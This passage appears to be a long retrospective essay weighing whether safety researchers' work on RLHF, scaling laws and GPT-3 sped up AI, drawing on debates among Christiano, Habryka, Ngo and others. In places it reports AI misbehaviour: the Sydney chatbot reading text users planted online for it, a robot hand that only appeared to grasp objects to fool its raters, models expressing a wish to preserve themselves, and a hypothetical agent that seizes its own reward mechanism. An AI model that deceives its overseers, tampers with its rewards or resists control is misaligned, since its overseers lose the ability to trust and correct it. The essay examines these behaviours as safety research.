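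Even if Branwen's guess was right, the comparison has other problems. A participant in the discussion noted that Sydney repeated itself heavily, whereas text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, though they also lacked RLHF. That points to poor supervised training. Habryka granted this was plausible but doubted it, and offered to bet that more supervised training without RLHF would still leave far worse failures than ChatGPT's. Sydney also read web pages as it answered, and some users planted text online for it to find. It had a different base model too. Microsoft said in March 2023 that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4.

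Microsoft first limited each conversation to five exchanges, a crude fix that kept the product on the market. Christiano had said that companies would find fixes like this for the most obvious problems.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument here. RLHF probably made ChatGPT somewhat better to talk to and easier to keep from giving objectionable answers, and it did so cheaply. OpenAI could probably have launched a successful chatbot without RLHF, though perhaps some months later and with more embarrassing incidents. Habryka's argument would look stronger if OpenAI would have been unwilling to release a chatbot without RLHF, but there is no direct evidence either way.

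### How independent the rivals were

Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant are weaker evidence than they seem that other companies were about to use RLHF anyway, because former OpenAI employees worked on both. Irving, the senior researcher on Sparrow, had worked at OpenAI. Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded, had trained its assistant with RLHF by 2022 but chose not to release it before ChatGPT came out.

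The group that built ChatGPT also had ties to alignment research. Christiano credited the product to the team of John Schulman, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early research agenda. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that a model able to look things up would be more honest. In the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues thank Christiano and Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, for suggesting the project.

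Ngo concludes that safety-minded researchers at each company justified their work by saying that someone else would do it, when that someone else was usually a person with the same worries and the same excuse. He calls this a colossal failure of coordination. Habryka similarly thought Schulman might have dropped the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted it. He thought Schulman wanted to make useful things, specialized in reinforcement learning, and had turned to language models because GPT-3 worked so well, so he would have built this or something equally good.

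The right counterfactual depends on who is making the choice. A single researcher deciding in 2018 whether to work on RLHF could fairly count Irving and Anthropic's future founders among the people who might do it instead. Someone asking whether the whole alignment community should have held back can't count them, because they would have held back too. That leaves teams such as those behind LaMDA and BlenderBot 3. Their work shows that chatbots trained on human ratings were coming anyway, but it is weaker evidence of when somebody would have added reinforcement learning.

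### Ten billion dollars

Habryka first estimated the harm in money. He guessed that by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano thought this unreasonable. AI investment also depended on the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google and Microsoft, the surprising success of the transformer, and many other things. If each gets this much credit, he argued, the total far exceeds the variation to be explained. The gap between what models could do and what the public believed they could do would also have closed before long, probably when GPT-4 came out. So he preferred to ask how many dollars of investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long.

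Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organizations and the rest coming from inside large companies. He guessed that the total might vary by 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. By those guesses, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on which products took off, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that.

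Christiano hadn't realized that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He was happy to accept a rise of 2% to 5%, which is what an extra $10 billion would be on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He also corrected part of his own objection, noting that independent causes combine by adding their variances rather than their effects. A hundred independent causes, each pushing investment up or down by $10 billion, together give a standard deviation of √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion, so there could be many causes of that size.

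The agreement on 2% to 5% depends on the large total, though, which another participant thought was inflated. If four technology companies were each spending $50 billion a year on AI, each could pay for some 55,000 people and their equipment, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The participant guessed that the major companies together were spending about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives a total of $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's share to nearly 7%.

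### From money to time

Suppose that AI spending doubles every year and that ChatGPT raised it permanently by a fraction *p*. Spending then reaches any given level earlier by the time it would otherwise have taken to grow by that fraction:

Δ = D × log₂(1 + p)

where D is the doubling time. With D at 52 weeks, a rise of 2% brings spending forward by 52 × log₂(1.02), or about 1.5 weeks. A rise of 5% brings it forward by about 3.7 weeks. Slower growth makes the same rise worth more time, because spending would have taken longer to get there unaided.

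| Lasting rise in spending | Weeks gained if spending doubles every year | Weeks gained if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| 25% | 16.7 | 33.5 |

A rise in spending that lasts only one year matters much less. If ChatGPT added 5% to a single year's spending and nothing afterwards, the total ever spent on AI would be about 0.3% higher three years later than it would otherwise have been, which would speed up AI by less than two days.

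Christiano's estimates are close to these. He guessed that a 2% to 5% rise in total investment would bring very powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Overall, he thought very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was going much more directly toward very powerful AI than the average AI dollar, and guessed that it counted for three to five times as much. Multiplying 2% to 5% by three to five gives an effective rise of 6% to 25%, which equals 4 to 17 weeks of growth at a yearly doubling. That multiplier could account for most of the gap between the two men's estimates. Habryka also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than the money alone would imply. After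 seeing the UBS figures, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF was responsible for half of the effect, as Habryka believed, its share of his figure is at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a supervised version would have done nearly as well, which implies a much smaller share. If that share were a tenth, for instance, RLHF would account for one to three days of a one-to-four-week effect.

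When spending arrives earlier, progress does not necessarily arrive earlier by the same amount. Chip factories take years to build, so some of a sudden influx of money only bids up the price of existing chips. The supply of experienced researchers is also slow to grow, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A good part of the money also goes into applications that don't help anyone learn how to build a stronger model. The true acceleration is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

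A change in the rate of growth would have the opposite effect. If the launch cut the doubling time from 12 months to 11.5, spending would be two and a half months ahead of its old path after five doublings, and the lead would keep growing. A new wave of students and founders might raise the growth rate, since their work attracts more money and people. The formula treats the launch as a single step up in spending, so it leaves out this effect.

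The release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, sets a rough upper limit on the speedup. If GPT-4 would have started the same rush by itself, then ChatGPT brought the rush forward by 15 weeks and powerful AI by less than that, because research and chip production were continuing in the meantime. The top of Habryka's range is possible only if GPT-4 would have attracted less attention, as it might have if OpenAI had offered it only to developers.

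Google's response fits both accounts. It announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so the launch clearly changed Google's plans. But Google could hardly have moved so fast without years of earlier work. Its language model LaMDA was already a year old, and *What just happened?* dates the start of DeepMind's first large language model to 2020. Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that the race to build larger models could only have started at OpenAI. Ngo disagrees, because computing was getting cheaper for everyone.

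AI investment boomed after the launch. Ngo cites figures showing that it accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world spends on oil and gas production. A one-off $10 billion is tiny by comparison, but if the launch made spending grow faster, both men's estimates from 2023 may be too low. The totals can't settle whether it did, because they don't show what investment would have been without ChatGPT.

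Christiano suspected that the number of people entering the field mattered more than the weeks of speedup. Habryka largely agreed, and was most worried about Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the leading AI labs and likely to make regulation harder. Another participant expected them to make regulation easier, since large firms often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and a series of startling products might frighten the public into demanding such rules.

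## Paul Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback, and the replies

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and why he still thought that was a good decision. The essay appeared on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT, and Christiano and Habryka had their argument about ChatGPT underneath it. Ngo answered parts of the essay in August 2026, in *What just happened?*, and other alignment researchers took sides in the comments.

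### Building the simple version first

Christiano's basic plan for alignment is to have people, perhaps with help from AI, judge a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then to train the model to take actions that score well. He always expected the plain version to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well until it could overpower its overseers, leaving them no time to correct it. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong if it worked.

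RLHF answered the dull objection and also provided components for more ambitious methods. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modeling, people evaluate a system with help from AI assistants already trained on easier tasks. Both methods need a model that can learn from human judgments. Christiano adds that it is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built. He also thinks that a safety community that avoided all useful engineering would be bad at putting its own ideas into practice later.

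Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that people can't easily check, made the related point in reply to Ngo that researchers need RLHF as a baseline for anything more elaborate. If they had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the arguing helped or whether the human labels alone produced the result.

Ngo replies that, to a first approximation, "this next thing never came." He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research of this kind, and neither got far. He also sees a mismatch between theory and engineering. Christiano's case for iterated amplification, a related scheme that combines many copies of a model to tackle harder questions, relied heavily on the idea that imitating people is safe, but the papers that followed also used reinforcement learning because it performed better.

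Christiano concedes part of this. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. He calls this the most convincing argument against the value of his work. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. So safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on ideas that suited smaller models.

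If debate needed models a hundred times larger, that seriously weakens the case for doing RLHF early. The point about baselines is a reason to do RLHF before debate, but not to do it as early as 2017. Having RLHF ready years in advance would have done little for debate, whereas companies could use RLHF as soon as they had a language model to sell.

The benefit also depends on whether the approach can work. Christiano accepts that if it can't, most of the claimed benefits disappear and the case against RLHF becomes strong. He doubts that it is bound to fail, because nearly all the arguments for failure apply to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. By the time such systems exist, AI might already have transformed alignment research. He considers it an open empirical question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thinks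 the existing arguments show that this is plausible but can't justify putting the probability at 90% rather than 50%. Ngo is more pessimistic about amplification in particular, and largely agrees with Yudkowsky that it hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between copies of the model.

### A small share of the field

Christiano's second argument was that one should expect safety researchers' accidental contribution to be a small part of total AI progress, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person in the field adds less than the one before. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this, but thought most critics hadn't looked at them realistically. He also argued that RLHF wasn't yet important to revenue, which Habryka disputed, and that the more important it became, the more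 certain somebody else was to build it.

Long after publishing the essay, Christiano added a footnote about his own contribution to speeding up AI. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He thought he might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Those figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about 4.4 days. He called them wild guesses and said there was room for debate in either direction.

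The footnote is in tension with the argument from numbers. Dividing progress by the number of researchers gives the effect of an average researcher, and Christiano was far from average. If 10,000 people had moved AI forward equally, each would account for 0.01% of progress, and 0.3% is thirty times that. Ngo goes further, arguing that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously have produced orders of magnitude more capabilities progress than equally clever mainstream researchers, even when they weren't trying to. That is hard to verify, but a few unusually influential people are enough to make the average misleading.

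Christiano also thinks that a week of acceleration in 2018 did little harm. If his work brought forward a public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused, and everything after it, by a week, the period of public attention and intense safety work would be just as long. The world would lose a week from the period before the awakening, when few people were doing anything to reduce the risk.

Raemon, a commenter on Ngo's essay, uses almost the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Raemon argues that AI systems will eventually misbehave in ways that chief executives and politicians notice, and that people will have about the same amount of time to respond whenever that happens. Reaching that point sooner therefore has no benefit, and it leaves researchers fewer years to work on problems that are hard to see and that companies have no commercial reason to solve. Christiano and Raemon largely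 agree that acceleration takes away these years, but disagree about how much they are worth.

Another commenter pointed out a weakness in Raemon's version. A problem can be obvious enough for a company to fix long before it is obvious enough to make the world pause, so nobody can count on having time to deal with it later.

### The overhang argument

Christiano's third argument is that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, which is potential for progress that builds up while people hold work back and that they can later use suddenly. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower until they realized their mistake and rushed to catch up.

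Christiano applies the same reasoning to money, and would much rather that the first training run able to transform society cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A company that has spent $1 billion can increase its spending tenfold fairly quickly if the result is startling. After a $10 billion run, the next tenfold increase costs $100 billion, which very few organizations could pay. Progress would then be slower just past the danger point, which is when Christiano wants it to be slow, because he expects most of the effective safety work to come from people studying systems that are close to dangerous.

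An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose AI capabilities depend only on how much computing power developers use, and the amount available starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. At first, developers use an eighth of what is available. Once they use 16 units, models begin to show the failures that alignment researchers need to study, and at 256 units, models are dangerous.

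In the first case, developers keep using an eighth of the maximum for six years. Then a startling product sets off a rush, and within a year they are using all of it. In the second case, a popular product appears early and they reach the maximum by year 2. The third case starts in the same way, but the early boom also pays for chip factories that open in year 4, and from then on the maximum quadruples every year. (If the boom comes late, as in the first case, its factories open after models are already dangerous.)

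| Invented case | Failures appear (year) | Models are dangerous (year) | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late rush | 6.25 | 8 | 1.75 |
| Early boom, fixed chip supply | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Early boom that expands chip supply | 4 | 6 | 2 |

If the chip supply is fixed, danger arrives in year 8 with or without the early boom, because the date depends on chips, and the boom gives researchers more than twice as long to study revealing models. If the boom expands the chip supply, danger arrives two years sooner. Researchers then gain only three months with revealing models and lose 2.25 years of earlier work, so the boom helps only if a year with those models is worth more than nine years without them.

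The argument therefore holds only if there is a bottleneck that early progress can't ease. It fails if progress compounds, as it does when early products pay for more chips, attract more researchers or help to write better software. Even Christiano claimed only that these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF, so some benefit would remain.

Ngo thinks safety researchers never settled on which bottleneck they were relying on. They found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding and the use of existing models, each time assuming some other constraint would hold progress back later. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever no safety researcher has yet decided to work on. He thinks that if they speed up every input in turn, no constraint is left. His examples outside research include safety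 advocates in Washington who worked on getting US visas for AI researchers, and people in AI governance who were considering starting a Europe-wide AI project.

Christiano applied the overhang argument to AI agents built on language models as well as to RLHF. Ngo quotes him as saying that if these agents are weak because of low investment, the neglect leaves "dry tinder" that will burn quickly once the incentives grow. Christiano granted that some progress depends on time passing, but still thought that more investment now would significantly slow progress later. Ngo replies that doing things earlier normally lets people do more later. He adds that Christiano himself had argued that AI's ability to improve AI would build up gradually, which implies that early gains compound.

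The argument was also easy to misuse. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the danger of a hardware overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories. Anyone worried that spare hardware would make a later jump in AI capabilities sharper should have been wary of adding so much more.

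Hardware was still the best candidate for a firm bottleneck, since factories take years to build. One commenter argued that chipmakers were already at capacity, so extra money couldn't produce more or better chips any sooner. But the investment boom since ChatGPT has put huge amounts of money into computing, which makes the third case in the table look more realistic than the second. Another commenter, who had once found the hardware argument extremely convincing, now thinks delaying the language model boom by four years would not have made later progress much faster.

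Ngo points out that many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI systems will improve their own algorithms very rapidly without needing more chips. Christiano, who is one of them, writes in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that this self-improvement might be strong enough to overcome limits on computing power. If it is, a shortage of chips gives much less protection than proponents of the overhang argument assumed.

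A defender of the argument replied that Ngo had misread it. Everyone agreed that acceleration would bring powerful AI sooner, but the claim was that progress would be slower at each level of capability. This can hold for self-improving software too, because a system that starts improving itself earlier has fewer chips to use. Another commenter agreed in principle but thought the timing was close to the worst possible, because self-improvement now seems likely to begin while hardware investment is growing fastest, well before developers have used up the spare computing power.

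Marks, who thinks most of Christiano's case holds up, called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked" in retrospect. That seems a fair judgment of how people used them. The mechanism is real, but it requires a constraint that the boom would not change. Chip supply did not qualify, because people set out to expand it during the boom.

### Keeping AI bad at what people want

Christiano also thinks that delaying AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want is unwise. He argues that RLHF does little for the abilities that make AI dangerous and speeds up AI development only indirectly, by making AI more useful. He compares avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. Such lobbying might make sense for someone who only wants lower taxes, but it probably increases the harm that taxes do to society.

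The comparison is unfair to critics who only wanted safety researchers to leave the problem to the companies that would profit from solving it. Declining to fix the tax code for free is different from lobbying against fixing it. But the comparison does apply to anyone who hopes that nobody will solve the problem, and the critics' plan gains time only if companies are slow to solve it.

One commenter on Ngo's essay argued that poor alignment might slow AI development. A company that releases a model it can't align risks lawsuits, arrests or regulation, and without releases it struggles to pay for the next model. On this view, each technique that improves alignment also speeds up AI development.

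Marks accepts that progress on alignment will almost inevitably speed up commercialization, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But he thinks developers compete mainly on intelligence, and that very capable models are valuable even when they are not well aligned. He also thinks today's models could do a great deal of harm but mostly refrain from it.

If Marks is right about the market, companies would release capable models anyway, and withholding alignment techniques would mainly make those models behave worse. If companies instead hold products back until they are reliable, withholding the techniques would gain time with less harm to users. Christiano and Critch disagreed about this in 2020.

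### Whether RLHF hides deeper problems

RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, and some bad answers look good enough to be approved. The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the objection that the method rewards a model for getting people to press "approve", even by deceiving them. It cites a simulated robot hand from Christiano's 2017 project that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. If training removes the visible faults and leaves the hidden ones, developers may conclude that a model is safe when it isn't.

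Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the raw behaviour. They can also use RLHF to create the problem on purpose, by training a model with a weak judge and then having a stronger judge check whether the model has learned to fool the weak one. This gives them a realistic, harmless example of the failure they fear most, in which an AI misleads or overpowers the people overseeing it.

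Christiano also doubts that companies without RLHF would have looked for deeper solutions. He expects they would have tried many cruder fixes first and used RLHF when those ran out. Microsoft's limit on the length of Sydney's conversations was one such fix.

Christiano's reply is strongest on research, where people choose what to study and can turn RLHF off. It is less reassuring about deployment, because a company that sells a polite chatbot has less reason to look for hidden faults than one whose chatbot insults people, even if the second company would have fixed the insults crudely.

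Some critics go further and argue that RLHF produces more dangerous models than imitation does. They say that a model that only predicts human text stays close to what real people write, whereas RLHF pushes it toward behaving like an agent with goals. The *Compendium* notes that larger RLHF models more often agree insincerely with users and express a wish to preserve themselves. But a commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the Anthropic study that reported this also found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF.

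Christiano thinks the claim is probably false for models of equal usefulness, though he is unsure and expects the difference to be small. He argues that supervised fine-tuning causes almost all the changes his critics blame on RLHF. He does accept one version of the worry, that a model trained to get high ratings may seek them by harmful means. By 2026 he was more worried about reinforcement learning in general. In his statement on joining the board, he writes that companies train AI agents "to get as much reward as they can" and that recent incidents suggest this can lead them to undermine human control. Many of those rewards no longer come from human judges, so his warning is not a judgement on RLHF itself, but it does make the worry he accepted in 2023 look more serious.

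### Research that has to justify itself

Christiano defends only some work on RLHF. He rejects the assumption that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and says researchers need to argue that their work will help with important failures. He favours work on getting correct answers where human judges can't easily tell what is correct, on cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers to users, and on preventing rare but very damaging errors. He expects this work to make AI more useful and to attract the same objections, but tentatively thinks it is worth doing.

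He also wants researchers to build small, safe examples of the failures that might eventually kill people, such as an agent that behaves well until it can seize control of its own rewards. A commenter worried that this research could also advance capabilities, and gave a hypothetical example. Alice trains an agent in a simulated world that includes its own reward mechanism, and the agent learns to tamper with it. She adds a penalty for getting close to tampering, and the tampering stops. Bob objects that real systems will pick up dangerous skills while exploring, without appearing to aim at anything dangerous. So they also start rewarding the agent for exploration. It improves steadily, leaves the mechanism alone for a long time, and then takes it over in a single episode.

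Alice and Bob now have a vivid demonstration of a treacherous agent. They may also have shown that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable. The commenter granted that researchers already knew about exploration rewards, so this experiment would reveal little. The concern was that the closer an example is to a truly dangerous system, the more researchers can learn from it about both preventing the danger and building the system.

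Christiano answered that the important step is to give a weak system the same motive that a strong one might have, which doesn't require finding new sources of ability. He thought weak and strong systems would be similar enough for researchers to learn a lot from several such cases. This answer works for the simplest experiments, but Bob's objection shows how trying to make experiments realistic can push researchers toward more capable agents.

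### What the people who built RLHF have said since

Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective at all, but finds it "very defensive". He complains that the original text did not mention ChatGPT, and that Christiano played down the effect of RLHF without discussing the InstructGPT results. The first complaint is fair, because an essay on the impact of RLHF published while ChatGPT was breaking records should have discussed ChatGPT directly, although Christiano did so at length in the comments.

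Ngo softened one part of his criticism after a commenter told him that Yudkowsky, usually a harsh judge of alignment research, had liked the 2020 summarization paper because the team had realized that the method breaks down under too much optimization pressure and had measured how much. Ngo said this might move him a bit away from thinking the work had failed predictably and toward thinking it was "a reasonable bet at the time".

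In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI as a member of its nonprofit board and of the committee that oversees safety. The OpenAI Foundation credited him with "foundational work" on RLHF when it announced the appointment. In his own statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He said that the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that one step developers can take is to slow development as needed. This is compatible with his 2023 essay, in which he argued that time is worth most when AI is close to being dangerous. He did not revisit his work on RLHF in the statement.

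Christiano also confirmed in the discussion of the appointment that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left. A commenter said it included a promise not to disparage the company, though Christiano disputed the legal and practical analysis the commenter relied on. The agreement is a reason for some caution about what he left unsaid. Still, he wrote in early 2023 that one could reasonably call the ChatGPT launch a "really destructive decision" by OpenAI.

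Irving, who started OpenAI's work on fine-tuning language models with human feedback, has been more openly uneasy. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained his move in April 2024 from Google DeepMind to the British government's AI Safety Institute. He wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies improves safety but also "speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks and thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He said it was a relief to do work at the institute that he was confident was good overall.

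Geoffrey Irving's complaint was partly about the pace of alignment research. TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024) says that during his eight years in industry he saw alignment progress slowly while capabilities advanced quickly. He concluded that companies would find it hard to put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they wanted to, so he turned to coordination between companies and governments. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he wrote that technical safety research was still too slow. He was leaving the institute for family reasons and planned to start a nonprofit alignment organization. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him that year, introduces him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new group working on superintelligence alignment.

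By then Irving wanted governments to slow the race immediately. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026), he expects superintelligence in two or three years and thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. These views don't imply that RLHF was a mistake. Irving accepts the critics' central premise that safety research at AI companies speeds up AI. Christiano also accepts it but considers the effect small.

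One researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team was blunter in the comments on Ngo's essay. They had studied what happens when a model trains too hard against an imperfect reward. They no longer endorse the original argument for how that work would help alignment, but remain confident that it did not advance capabilities. They also remember telling the WebGPT team at the time that web access would not make models honest in the way that mattered.

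Jan Leike took over Christiano's team, John Schulman led the group behind ChatGPT, and Ryan Lowe led the work that produced InstructGPT. Ngo, who calls on influential people in the field to account publicly for their decisions, cites no retrospective by any of the three. Unless they have given one elsewhere, Christiano's essay and Irving's few sentences are the main public judgments by people who led the early work.

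## Building larger language models for the sake of safety research

In his argument with Habryka, Christiano said that "the big argument for negative impact" from OpenAI's safety researchers had little to do with RLHF. It was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. RLHF adjusts an existing model, and ChatGPT needed a good one to start from. Christiano didn't accept that their help had done more harm than good, but he found that disagreement more interesting than the one over RLHF.

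### Why safety researchers wanted a bigger model

In *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) described the plan that made language models attractive. His team would ask people many questions about what is good and train AI on the answers. Once AI became more capable than its human judges, those judges would need help from methods such as debate, in which two agents would make a total of 20 to 100 statements.

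An agent that has learned only to play Atari games can't do any of this, and the first GPT model, from 2018, was also too limited. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao writes that Amodei wanted to use human feedback for more than teaching simulated backflips and saw language models as a good way to do it. He told her in 2019, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". *What just happened?* quotes a blunter account by Irving from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind. The team had struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions, and then thought, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger."

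Amodei also told Hao that, more generally, nobody knew what artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, would look like or when it would arrive. So OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of the same difficulties, hoping that handling those well would prepare it for AGI. Hao objects that this only makes sense if AGI is coming anyway, because otherwise the practice systems may be what brings it about.

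Mallaby lists Christiano, along with Amodei and Irving, as a supporter of aggressive scaling, the strategy of training ever larger models. Ngo says Mallaby is wrong about Christiano, who told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo also understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. But Ngo can't find any public criticism of the company by Christiano from his time there, and thinks people therefore saw the quality of Christiano's research as support for OpenAI's whole approach.

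The argument for building a bigger model has three steps: a stronger language model makes human feedback work on language, that feedback makes debate and similar methods possible, and those methods help to align dangerous systems. If each step had an even chance of holding, the chance of getting the full benefit would be one in eight, but the stronger model would exist whether or not they held.

The first step held, but simple feedback did not need a model nearly as large as GPT-3, since the work on style and summaries had succeeded with models less than a hundredth of its size. The second step mostly failed at the time, even with GPT-3, which was too small for what feedback was meant to lead to. Nobody knew this in 2019, but researchers could have scaled up more gradually and paused at the first size that worked.

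They could also have studied debate without a language model. Irving said in the same talk that debate's success would depend on how well human judges reason, and that OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists to run experiments on people.

### The scaling laws paper

Irving's slides divide OpenAI's safety staff into four teams. One of them, Foresight, was assigned to study how neural networks scale, partly to help predict if and when AGI might arrive. OpenAI therefore counted research on scaling as safety research.

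The best-known answer to Foresight's question came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Amodei guided the project throughout. They measured each model by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, the loss depends on the number of parameters N in a very regular way:

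L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so each doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the full GPT-2, and 1.60 for 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. Since e^2.30 is about 10 and e^1.60 is about 5, a loss of 2.30 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between ten equally likely continuations, and a loss of 1.60 to a choice between five.

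The second figure extrapolates 117-fold beyond the largest model in the study. It also assumes unlimited data of the same kind, so it isn't GPT-3's actual loss. But a laboratory deciding whether to pay for a huge model could make this sort of forecast.

Loss also fell predictably with more data (an exponent of 0.095) and more computing power (0.050). Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such scaling laws are local empirical models whose slopes may differ under different conditions.

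Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. The model's shape hardly mattered, and one with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

A scaling law could speed up the field more than a training method like RLHF. A training method improves a model that somebody has already paid for, while a scaling law helps persuade people to pay for the next one, because they can predict what the money will buy. Anyone with enough money could act on the paper without OpenAI's code, and its finding that a model's shape matters little meant that they didn't need a new design either. Later training methods also achieve more with larger models. DeepMind researchers corrected the recipe in 2022, in favour of smaller models and more data, but the case for spending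 more still held.

The paper may not have done so much by itself, for two reasons. First, the formula predicts loss, and nobody could tell from a loss of 1.60 whether a model could translate or write programs. OpenAI answered that question four months later by publishing GPT-3. Second, the basic finding was not new. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) cites 2017 work by Hestness and colleagues for the observation that performance often depends predictably on model size, data and computing power. That earlier work did not set off a race, which suggests that GPT-3's demonstration of what a large model could do mattered more than the scaling curve.

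Ngo credits the paper with doing a lot to alert academic researchers to the possibility of AGI. He first also cited it as proof that Amodei wouldn't withhold even work that obviously sped up AI, but he withdrew this claim after two replies. One commenter said OpenAI had delayed publishing the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Both claims are second-hand, and Ngo still finds it odd that a paper would be published against the wishes of the team's leader. Keeping it secret for longer would probably have achieved little once GPT-3 was public.

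### GPT-3 and the other laboratories

Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. At a plausible rate of 30 trillion operations a second per chip, the computation would have taken about 12 days. Several large technology companies could have afforded that, but they had nobody senior who believed it was worth doing.

As Ngo understands it, Amodei wanted a larger model both for safety research and to extend OpenAI's lead over China. The second reason is an ordinary argument for racing, and it would have applied even if human feedback had worked perfectly on small models.

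GPT-3 got less public attention than ChatGPT later did, but Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 made a bigger difference to total AI investment than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. He put ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks of acceleration, so on his view GPT-3's was probably at least two months.

DeepMind, where Ngo worked from 2018 to 2020, is the clearest case of a rival being influenced. Its leaders were scientists with strong views about which algorithms mattered, and they paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2, which they saw as engineering. Demis Hassabis thought language was of limited value to an AI with no experience of the world. DeepMind's small AGI team trained agents to control simulated bodies, and for a while the team was building a huge virtual world called Gaia where the agents could hunt and eat each other.

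Then Irving arrived from OpenAI and, according to Mallaby, "tipped the balance". He couldn't openly say that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he told his new colleagues to do better. He also rewrote a paper from his time at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", which argued that text already contains what people have learned from living in the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

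The safety argument for scaling spread from one company to another when a safety researcher moved between them. Irving and Amodei each had reasons that sounded good inside their own company. Together they helped start a race between laboratories, although OpenAI's policy staff, as Irving described their work in 2019, were supposed to help avoid such races.

### Whether others would have done it

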